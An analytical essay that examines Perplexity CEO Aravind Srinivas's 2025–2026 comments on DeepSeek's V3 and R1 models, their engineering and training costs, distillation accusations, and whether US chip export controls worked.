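# Aravind Srinivas on DeepSeek, Chinese AI labs and the US–China AI race

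## Srinivas, Perplexity and the DeepSeek releases

Aravind Srinivas is co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company whose search product answers questions in prose, using AI models that other companies develop. In January 2025 news outlets in several countries quoted him on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that had grown out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek had just released two strong models for anyone to download: V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024, and R1, which works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Srinivas thought that a shortage of advanced chips had pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, and that American attempts to hold China back had not worked. He thought American companies could safely run DeepSeek's models but would be unwise to depend on them. He wanted the United States to build better models and put less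 effort into stopping the Chinese ones.

Srinivas comes from Chennai, studied electrical engineering and took a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Fortune profile by Kahn (2025), *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google*, he interned at OpenAI and at Google's AI labs, including Google DeepMind in London about halfway through the doctorate. After finishing it, he worked full-time at OpenAI for a year. He left in 2022 to start Perplexity with three co-founders, and they launched its product a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

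### Perplexity's business and its interest in cheap models

Perplexity answers a question by searching the web and giving the results to a language model, which writes a short answer with footnotes to the pages. The founders built the search, interface and citations, but paid to use another company's model. They started with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI sold by the query, and later offered models from several companies. By January 2025, paying subscribers could choose from models including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity AI Deploys Chinese DeepSeek AI Model*.

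Srinivas has given two accounts of why Perplexity did not train a large model itself. He told Kahn that the founders were short of money, when a training run could cost tens of millions of dollars, and that he already expected models to become commodities, interchangeable and competing on price. Six months earlier he had given Deirdre Bosa of CNBC a different explanation, recorded in GoTranscript's *China's AI Leap* (2025), a machine transcript of the broadcast. He said that at the start of 2024 nobody had matched OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Perplexity had little reason to try if teams with far more money could not catch up. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different moments. But a market in which nobody can catch the leader is hardly a commodity market, so hindsight may have influenced what he told Kahn about his early expectations. The explanation he gave Bosa no longer held after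 DeepSeek released V3, and he told her that American companies, including his own, had "no excuse anymore" not to attempt something similar.

Perplexity gains when models get cheaper. "We benefit a lot from model commoditization," Srinivas told Bosa. He was thinking of the free users, who ask many quick questions and expect not to pay. Perplexity has to cover the cost of each answer, and at that time it did so partly through an experiment with advertising. DeepSeek (2024) announced a price for V3, from 8 February 2025, of $0.27 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $1.10 per million tokens that it wrote. Srinivas put that at about a tenth of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model and a fifteenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He said Perplexity was already beginning to use V3. But if everyone can buy good models cheaply, he added, Perplexity must find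 something else to sell to its subscribers. He suggested a research agent that would search for a quarter of an hour and return an analyst's report.

His company had other, partly conflicting interests in the matter. DeepSeek's free chat app competed with Perplexity for users. Nvidia, the American chipmaker whose sales to China the US government restricts, is one of Perplexity's investors. Perplexity also buys a great deal of computing on Nvidia hardware. Axios' *Perplexity inks deal to use CoreWeave's data centers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Perplexity signed a multiyear contract for dedicated Nvidia clusters to run its models. During the weeks of the DeepSeek releases, Perplexity was also bidding to merge with the American business of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Nusca's *Breaking down Perplexity's TikTok bid* (2025) covered the bid on the morning of 27 January.

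When Bosa raised the warnings of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about letting China win, Srinivas told her to separate what Altman says from what is in Altman's self-interest. The same caution applies to Srinivas's own claims, especially his forecasts that models will become cheap and interchangeable and his reassurance that an American company can use Chinese ones. Even his call for American labs to out-compete DeepSeek suits Perplexity, which buys models and benefits from having more suppliers. His comments on DeepSeek's engineering need less caution, because other researchers could check them against the technical paper DeepSeek had published.

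### The two models and the chip rules

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access to those models. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, so anyone with enough hardware could download, run and alter the models.

Srinivas calls such models "open source", as most of the industry does. "Open weights" is more exact, because DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the full training code. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek described the training text as "high-quality and diverse" and, as the programmer Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, gave no further details. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source. On its forum, a contributor to the thread *DeepSeek-R1* wrote that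 R1 "is not Open Source AI", but credited DeepSeek with opening many of its software tools. When Bosa raised a version of this objection, Srinivas replied that few people have the resources to repeat a training run anyway, and that DeepSeek had disclosed far more than most of its competitors.

DeepSeek released V3's weights without documentation on 25 December 2024 and published the paper a day later. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any given piece of text. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at under $6 million, the figure that made the model famous. In the summary accompanying her video *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance*, Bosa (2025) wrote that V3 had beaten leading models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in third-party tests. Srinivas was more measured, telling her that V3 was better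 on some benchmarks and worse on others, and roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation per question and helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, and DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on a par with o1. The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open source language model* reported that V3 came with DeepSeek's own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited military applications. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence common in software, and expressly invited others to train their own models on R1's outputs.

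DeepSeek did this work under American export controls, which since October 2022 had restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia could not sell its H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, to Chinese customers, so it designed the H800 for them, with slower links between chips to comply with the rules. It sold the H800 in China lawfully until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. That stopped new sales, but Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already owned. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on H800s. Bosa's narration described this as "sidestepping the rules", which is misleading because the original rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 in China.

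### The CNBC interview and what followed

Srinivas appears to have written no policy paper on China, chips or open models, so his position has to be pieced together from interviews, short posts on X and LinkedIn, and Perplexity's product decisions. The conversation with Bosa is his fullest statement from 2025, but many people who shared it got its subject wrong.

CNBC published the video on 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out. The first fifteen minutes are Bosa's report, which covers both V3 and R1. The other twenty-five are the interview with Srinivas, who discussed only V3. He went through the V3 paper in some detail and spoke of a DeepSeek reasoning model as still to come. When Bosa suggested that DeepSeek would probably turn to reasoning next, he answered "A hundred percent" and said he was excited to see what the lab would produce.

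CNBC gave no recording date for the conversation, but Bosa most likely interviewed Srinivas within a day or two of 7 January, about two weeks before R1's public release. She mentions that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had named Perplexity in his keynote "the other night", and Huang gave that keynote at the CES trade show in Las Vegas on the evening of 6 January. She also interviewed the investor Chetan Puttagunta of Benchmark for the same report, and later told viewers, in a broadcast transcribed as GoTranscript's *AI Race*, that she had recorded that interview on 7 January.

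His forecast about reasoning came true quickly, though it was a safe one. DeepSeek had already released a web preview called R1-lite, which Verdict dates to November 2024. It was free for up to fifty messages a day, and DeepSeek promised to release the full model openly. The DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning Revealed* described the preview as comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. According to the V3 paper, in a passage Willison quoted on 26 December, DeepSeek had used R1-series models to teach V3 to reason. If anything, Srinivas was too cautious. He told Bosa that nobody had yet built a system quite like o1, and expected several companies to have one by the end of 2025.

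Srinivas made his larger claims before he had seen R1. When he said that China "ended up catching up anyway", his evidence was a model in the class of GPT-4o, and he said OpenAI still had a lead in reasoning. The roughly $5 million he cited was for V3, and he gave no figure for R1.

Much of this was lost as the interview spread. On 25 January, Small Wars Journal's *How China's "new" AI model DeepSeek is threatening U.S. dominance* (2025) presented the video as an examination of R1. Two days later, Business Today's *'Necessity drives innovation'* (2025) put his remarks in an article on R1 and the success of DeepSeek's app, and changed his words. Srinivas had used the proverb "necessity is the mother of invention", which CNBC also used as a chapter title for the video. He then said, in effect, that it is always worth looking for a more efficient method unless someone can prove that none is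 possible. In Business Today's version, he says that a more efficient approach can always be found so long as it is mathematically possible, which is close to a tautology. ChainCatcher's *CEO of American AI Company Perplexity* (2025), which relayed his comments on 29 January, did keep his reference to the V3 model. The machine transcript also contains errors (it calls the company "DeepSea" for pages at a stretch), so it is safest to quote him in short phrases that the context confirms.

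In the days after R1's release, Srinivas posted on X that he disagreed with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, who wanted India to concentrate on applications. Gupta (2025) described the dispute on 23 January in *How Perplexity Chief Aravind Srinivas Made Headlines This Week*. Perplexity had itself built applications on other people's models, but Srinivas's position fits what he had told Bosa, that V3 had changed his mind about who could afford to train a model.

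By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had reached first place in Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and investors sold Nvidia's shares that day. Nolan (2025), in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia's AI dominance*, reported that investors seemed to doubt the future need for the most advanced chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American corporate history, according to a Financial Times figure in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Srinivas congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that he looked forward to using all its models. The same day, in a post that the newsletter AI Breakfast reproduced, he announced that R1 was available on Perplexity and called it the most powerful reasoning model in the world. Some users worried about where their questions would go, and by the next morning Business Today's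 *'None of your data goes to China'* (2025) had reported his reply that Perplexity ran the model only in American and European data centres.

His tone was cooler in a LinkedIn post that The American Bazaar reprinted. Srinivas still called DeepSeek a significant advance, but he warned that an AI model must not become "a censored propaganda machine for China" and advised people to use Perplexity instead of DeepSeek. The exact date of the post is uncertain. He mentions having brought R1 to Perplexity, so he wrote it on or after 27 January, and his remark that doubts about DeepSeek's costs are growing suggests that some days had passed. The warning is hard to separate from the advertisement. When a model is free to download but avoids certain political subjects, a company can attract users by offering a version that covers them, and Perplexity later published one.

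He returned to the chip rules on the 20VC podcast, in an episode dated 15 June 2026. Perplexity's annualised revenue had by then tripled since the start of the year and passed $500 million, according to the notes for 20VC's *Aravind Srinivas* (2026). The producers put "How Export Controls Helped Not Hurt China" in the title, but his own verdict was more mixed.

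## Why he thought scarce chips made DeepSeek efficient

In an interview transcribed by GoTranscript, Bosa asked Srinivas what was at stake between China and the United States. Srinivas began by saying that Chinese labs had to make do with lower-end chips, almost as if they were working a generation behind. He said this hurt them because bigger models tend to be smarter. But the shortage, he added, also forced DeepSeek's engineers to look for workarounds, and so they "ended up building something a lot more efficient".

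He thought American labs could not easily recreate those conditions because "it's hard to fake scarcity". In his view, a company that raises $10 billion and spends 80% of it on a computing cluster is unlikely to find the solution that someone with $5 million would. He did not blame the richer companies for spending, since they were trying to move as fast as possible. That month, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) similarly argued that the American rules might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

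Srinivas conflated a shortage of chips with a shortage of money. Export controls make advanced chips hard to get, but they do not make a lab poor, and DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund. Testing his claim requires separating the parts of V3's engineering that DeepSeek needed because of the chip rules from those any lab would have wanted.

### The techniques in the V3 paper

He started with the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 divides most of its parameters into small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so each token uses only 37 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the model's hardware, reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Any lab would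 welcome that saving, whatever chips it had. Srinivas said that others had struggled to catch up with OpenAI "especially in the MOE architecture", which suggests that OpenAI, the best-funded American lab, had adopted the design without a chip shortage forcing it to.

A mixture of experts is harder to train because the experts are on different chips, and if the router keeps choosing the same few, some chips are overloaded while others are idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training reduces, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method, which helps anyone who trains such a model. DeepSeek gave each expert a number, called a bias, and added it to the router's score for that expert when picking the top eight. After every training step, it slightly lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised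 that of underused ones. The bias affected only which experts were chosen, and V3 still weighted their outputs by the original scores. Srinivas said DeepSeek had balanced the experts "without adding additional hacks". That is nearly right, though DeepSeek kept a very small conventional penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

The 8-bit training has more to do with scarcity. Labs commonly use 16 bits for each number in a model. Using 8 halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed of the arithmetic, but 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, and a few unusually large numbers can make the rest less accurate. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, so they moved the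 running totals to more precise registers at regular intervals. They kept the most sensitive parts at higher precision, including the attention layers, the router and the master copy of the weights. In trials on two smaller models, the error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

Srinivas believed that most American labs still trained in 16 bits, with OpenAI as a possible exception. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time. Zhao and colleagues claim only that nobody had trained a large open model this way before. Closed labs seldom publish their methods, so DeepSeek may have been the first to explain the technique at this scale even if other labs were already using it.

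He also praised the stability of V3's training run. Large training runs can suffer loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error, after which engineers may have to go back to a saved copy and repeat the work. Srinivas recalled a claim that most of V3's training was stable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports no irrecoverable spikes and no return to an earlier copy in the entire run. DeepSeek had tried each technique on small models before committing to one full-scale run. Stability matters most to a lab with few chips, which has the least computing time to spare for repeating weeks of training.

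Srinivas did not mention DeepSeek's clearest response to the chip rules, which was its work to limit delays from slow links between chips. For the H800, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A mixture-of-experts model such as V3 needs fast links because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Without countermeasures, V3 would have needed about as much time for communication as for computing. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. It sent the token once to each server over the slower network between servers, then passed it from chip to chip within the server. Its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that computes on one portion of the work while the data for another is in transit. They also set aside 20 of each chip's processing units just to move data, and avoided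 tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a model's calculations across chips, because the slower links made it inefficient.

A lab with H100s would have had less reason to go to this trouble, so the chip shortage did shape DeepSeek's engineering. Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

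### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the base model, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. The same number of GPU-hours equals about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Srinivas's round numbers of $5 million and 60 days were close to these figures.

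He called the $5 million the "total compute budget", but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which would include any failed attempts. It also omits salaries and the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. Only part of that should be attributed to V3, since DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and also used them for trading, research and answering users. But the final training run is usually the smaller part of a lab's research computing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found this at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai.

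This weakens his contrast between the company with $10 billion and the one with $5 million, because he was comparing all the money one company had raised with the cost of a single training run at the other.

### Twenty to thirty times fewer chips

Srinivas told Bosa that V3's 2,048 H800s were equivalent to about 1,500 H100s, and that GPT-4 had needed 20 to 30 times as many chips. OpenAI has not published how many it used. The amount of arithmetic is a better comparison than the number of chips, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on A100s, the generation before the H100, which did much less work per second.

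A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a slightly higher total, 3.7 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates around 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so V3 took roughly a sixth of GPT-4's computation. That is a large saving for a model that Srinivas put in the same class as the later GPT-4o, but far smaller than the gap he described.

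Meta is a better comparison because it published its figures. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that training Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, about eleven times as many as V3, and that V3 looked like the stronger model. Meta's model also uses about eleven times as many parameters per token (405 billion against 37 billion), and it trained on almost the same amount of text. By the same rule of thumb, both labs got about 330 trillion operations per second from each chip, although Meta had unrestricted H100s.

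Srinivas's argument depends on where DeepSeek's savings came from. Its 8-bit arithmetic and careful handling of communication seem to have kept it level with Meta in the work done per chip. The elevenfold saving came from the mixture of experts, which is useful with any chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* supports this. It estimates that the run achieved only about 23% of its chips' theoretical 8-bit speed, and attributes V3's advantage over Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the computation and performed worse, to algorithmic progress.

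His view still has some merit. A lab with two thousand chips has a strong reason to accept the difficulties of training a mixture of experts, which a rich lab can avoid by training a dense model. The figures cannot show whether DeepSeek would have chosen a mixture of experts even with plenty of chips.

### Whether costs were falling anyway

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, thought V3's cost was unremarkable. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. American labs had trained models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of a year before V3, so an equally good model would be expected to cost three or four times less by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind those models, which would halve the expected cost again. It would therefore be "on trend"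 for V3 to cost about eight times less than they did. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, and Amodei said that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

The result depends heavily on the fourfold guess. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone brought a 1.68-fold gain a year, and at that pace V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei also runs a competitor and was writing in defence of export controls. But Patel and colleagues used the same fourfold figure, and Amodei praised DeepSeek's engineering, especially its progress with mixture of experts and with the memory a model needs while it answers. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes of this memory per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

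If Amodei is right about the trend, American labs were cutting costs just as quickly without a shortage, so scarcity isn't necessary for efficiency. Amodei also denied that export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, citing reports that it had some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, within a factor of two or three of the major American labs. Patel and colleagues gave the same total and thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. They attributed DeepSeek's success instead to its being small, funding itself and running most of its own data centres, which let it try new ideas quickly at every level from the chips up. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as scarcity does.

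Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, complained in an interview that DeepSeek's $6 million figure seemed to count only the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He was right, but DeepSeek had said so itself, so the exaggeration was mostly in how others used the number. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models, but he gave no figures, so the claim can't be checked.

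### Copying and distillation

When asked which model it was, V3 sometimes answered that OpenAI had made it. Bosa asked Srinivas about the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained V3 on ChatGPT's output. He replied that the web was already full of such text. People paste AI-written comments into LinkedIn and X, often without removing the tell-tale phrases, and a lab that collects web pages will pick them up. He would not dismiss DeepSeek's technical achievement because of the suspicion.

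DeepSeek later gave much the same explanation as Srinivas. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, its paper on R1, it says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include such material on purpose. DeepSeek is the accused party, however, and its account covers only the first and largest stage of training, not the selected examples it used to tune V3 afterwards.

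The R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025 after peer review, gives better evidence of original work than the appendix does. For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked which were correct. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average, measuring each one's advantage as its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This saved memory because the usual method needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from V3's base model without any worked examples, and its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

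Copied solutions cannot explain that rise, although V3's base model had already been trained on a lot of reasoning from the web. A researcher told Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that it was now "fairly clear" from the evidence that this kind of training alone can produce very high performance. Reviewers of a paper can judge its method but cannot inspect all the training data.

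Srinivas also replied that "everybody copies everybody in this field". Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. This argument is weaker because Google published the transformer for others to use, whereas OpenAI's terms of service forbid training a competing model on its outputs. By February 2025, as Sun and Mackenzie noted, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained such outputs. Hassabis also thought DeepSeek had distilled some Western models, but gave no specifics. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation.

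The presence of stray ChatGPT text on the web doesn't rebut a charge that a lab deliberately collected a rival's outputs. If DeepSeek did so, some of its models' quality came from other companies' spending, and the cost comparison overstates its efficiency. DeepSeek would still have done its own engineering, since nobody can learn how to keep 2,048 H800s busy from ChatGPT's answers.

### What he concluded, and what he predicted

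Srinivas applied the lesson to Perplexity, which had assumed it could not afford to train models. In his dispute with Nandan Nilekani, he wrote that India "fell into the same trap".

He was right that a good model no longer required hundreds of millions of dollars for the training run. But a newcomer would also have to find the chips and a team able to use them, and pay for failed experiments. It might avoid some of those experiments by learning from DeepSeek's papers. Epoch AI looked for signs that companies following the leaders need less experimentation, and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final runs, as one would expect if followers needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai did not.

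His forecasts did well, partly because they were modest. He told Bosa that 2025 would bring an open model at least as good as GPT-4o and much cheaper. By his own account, V3 already nearly met that description, although the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says it trailed GPT-4o on factual questions in English.

Srinivas expected rival reasoning models by the end of 2025, but by May Zhao and colleagues could already list models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, ByteDance and Alibaba. Google had released one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, about a month before R1, and so before Srinivas told Bosa that nobody had yet matched o1. He thought reasoning would become a commodity, as ordinary language models had. Amodei predicted that the number of competitors would soon shrink again, because reasoning training was cheap only while it was new and the leaders would spend far more on it. The May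 list supports Srinivas, at least on the number of companies able to build such a model.

Srinivas declined to guess whether reasoning models would ever be efficient enough to run on a phone. DeepSeek took a step in that direction when it released R1 by also publishing several much smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs.

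## Whether export controls worked and how America should compete

When Deirdre Bosa asked Srinivas in January 2025 whether China's progress worried him, he answered that whatever America had done to keep China from catching up "didn't even matter". Later in the interview, as transcribed by GoTranscript, he said America should not focus all its energy on "banning them, stopping them", but should out-compete the Chinese labs and "just be better". He asked the government to stop treating the chip rules as the main strategy, but did not ask it to repeal them.

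Yet when he listed China's disadvantages earlier in the conversation, he put its lack of access to American hardware first. Together, the two remarks suggest that the controls handicapped DeepSeek, but not enough to stop it from building a model in GPT-4o's class. He also told Bosa that a company trying to move faster than its competitors would still want the best chips.

Srinivas understated DeepSeek's resources when he said it had roughly as much computing power as American PhD students. Hardly any student can use 2,048 H800s for two months, as DeepSeek did for V3, and the company owned many more chips than that. Understating its supply makes the export controls look more futile.

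### What V3 shows about the chip rules

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, explains how Nvidia came to sell the H800 legally in China. The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip that complied, which would leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a model from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing tiny fuses, a feature meant for isolating manufacturing defects. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the links of its A100, sold the result as the A800, and needed only minor re-engineering to make the H800.

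Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but it did not change them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year through October 2023, though that includes chips with little use in AI.

V3 is therefore good evidence against the first set of rules, which the US government had replaced 14 months before DeepSeek released the model. It provides little evidence about the tighter ones. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argues that if the controls had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use Nvidia's H20, which has about 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Other things being equal, V3's 57-day run would then have taken about a year on the same number of chips, or needed about 14,000 chips to finish in 57 days. CSIS cites an industry estimate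 that DeepSeek and its parent had 30,000 H20s. The tighter rules might therefore have made V3 slower and more expensive to train without preventing it.

### The arguments over keeping them

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion to Srinivas, arguing that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. He said that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, so they do not buy fewer chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a while, and perhaps for longer, because AI could help them build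 better AI.

On this view, DeepSeek having a few tens of thousands of chips does not show that the policy failed, since the aim was to deny China millions. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. That now looks less certain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but nobody has established how many.

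RAND emphasizes that a lab needs chips for experiments, most of which fail, and for answering users, as well as for the final training run. A shortage can therefore limit how many models a lab develops and how many people it can serve, even if it trains one very good model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

Direct evidence of this came in April 2026, when DeepSeek previewed its V4 models, the large Pro and the small Flash. DeepSeek said Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters. DeepSeek could train a strong model but could not yet offer it cheaply to everyone. American labs had shortages too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised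 prices and imposed usage limits to manage demand.

RAND also disputes the claim that controls backfire by making Chinese labs more efficient. It argues that if less computing power led to better innovation, small startups would be ahead of the companies that have spent more than $500 million on AI chips. But startups are also short of money and staff, so this comparison has the same flaw as Srinivas's contrast between the lab with $10 billion and the lab with $5 million. RAND's point about timing is stronger. DeepSeek's parent had bought 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and Chinese companies had months to stockpile other components while American officials prepared new rules.

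RAND and CSIS both wanted the government to close the gaps in the controls, but CSIS expected less from doing so. CSIS says the policy depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and its chipmaking partner SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. It concludes that in both cases controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. In February 2025, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

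Brookings, another Washington think tank, came closest to Srinivas's view. It argued that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, and warned that broad controls would cost American chipmakers sales. It thought the controls would do little for America's lead in AI because Chinese companies could buy restricted chips on the black market or use chips in other countries remotely. It advised the United States to stay ahead through investment and light regulation instead of trying to hold its competitors back.

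The efficiency argument is only partly right, because much of V3's saving came from a design that any lab would want. But Brookings also warned that China would eventually make its own leading chips and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. That danger would exist even if DeepSeek had learned nothing from the chip shortage, because controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

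### His verdict in June 2026

Srinivas was more divided by the time 20VC asked him whether export controls had helped or hurt the United States. He said it was too early to tell. They had helped in the short term, he said, and he believed they were the only reason open models were about 12 months behind the frontier. But in the long term they might make China a "potent competitor" in chips, power and data centres.

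This is a real change from "didn't even matter", since a year's lead would be a large effect. The episode's title includes only the second half of his answer and presents a possibility as a fact. The topic list on the same page is more accurate because it leaves open whether the controls have "accidentally made China stronger".

### Huawei chips and the memory problem

To explain the long-term danger, Srinivas described how DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's chips. A language model stores some numbers for every token in a text so that it does not have to process the whole text again each time it writes a new one. This stored data, called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), grows with the length of the text. The model reads from it constantly, so it normally sits in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and packed close to the processor. The United States restricted exports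 of that memory to China in December 2024.

Srinivas said that DeepSeek was shrinking the cache to fit on ordinary solid-state drives, the kind of storage found in laptops. Its models would then need less high-bandwidth memory, so American restrictions on that memory would limit Chinese chips less.

DeepSeek's own papers confirm the first part. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro's cache for a million-token text is a tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's. Most of the saving comes from merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine every four tokens into one entry and use only the 1,024 most relevant entries, while others combine 128 tokens at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published three months after the podcast, reports a further cut to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's figure. At that rate, a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, compared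 with about 70 gigabytes at V3's rate of about 70 kilobytes per token.

The part about solid-state drives is less accurate. The cache that the model reads as it writes is "always in HBM", according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. DeepSeek keeps a copy on drives for at least 72 hours in case another request begins with the same text, as happens when a user continues a long conversation. Reading the copy saves DeepSeek from computing those entries again, but they still have to be in fast memory when the model uses them. The model's weights take up memory too. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would occupy about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. DeepSeek needs less high-bandwidth memory for each user, so it can serve more people with the chips it has, but it still needs a great deal.

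He was also right that DeepSeek had begun to design for Huawei hardware, though not exclusively. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to overlap communication with computation, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend processors. In ordinary use, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster with this technique than strong versions without it.

The paper also calculates how fast the links between chips need to be. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the model and *d* the width of the expert. Dividing one by the other gives 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of link speed can therefore support about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and links faster than that ratio requires bring little further benefit. This continues the work DeepSeek began on the H800, and it helps with any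 chip whose links are slow. DeepSeek was also able to drop V3's rule limiting each token to at most four servers.

But DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia. The public version of this software runs on Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis found that V4-Pro worked well from the beginning on widely used open software for Nvidia hardware, while Huawei also demonstrated support on the first day. Huawei said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, but The Daily Star notes that DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia's. The South China Morning Post reported that the leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training.

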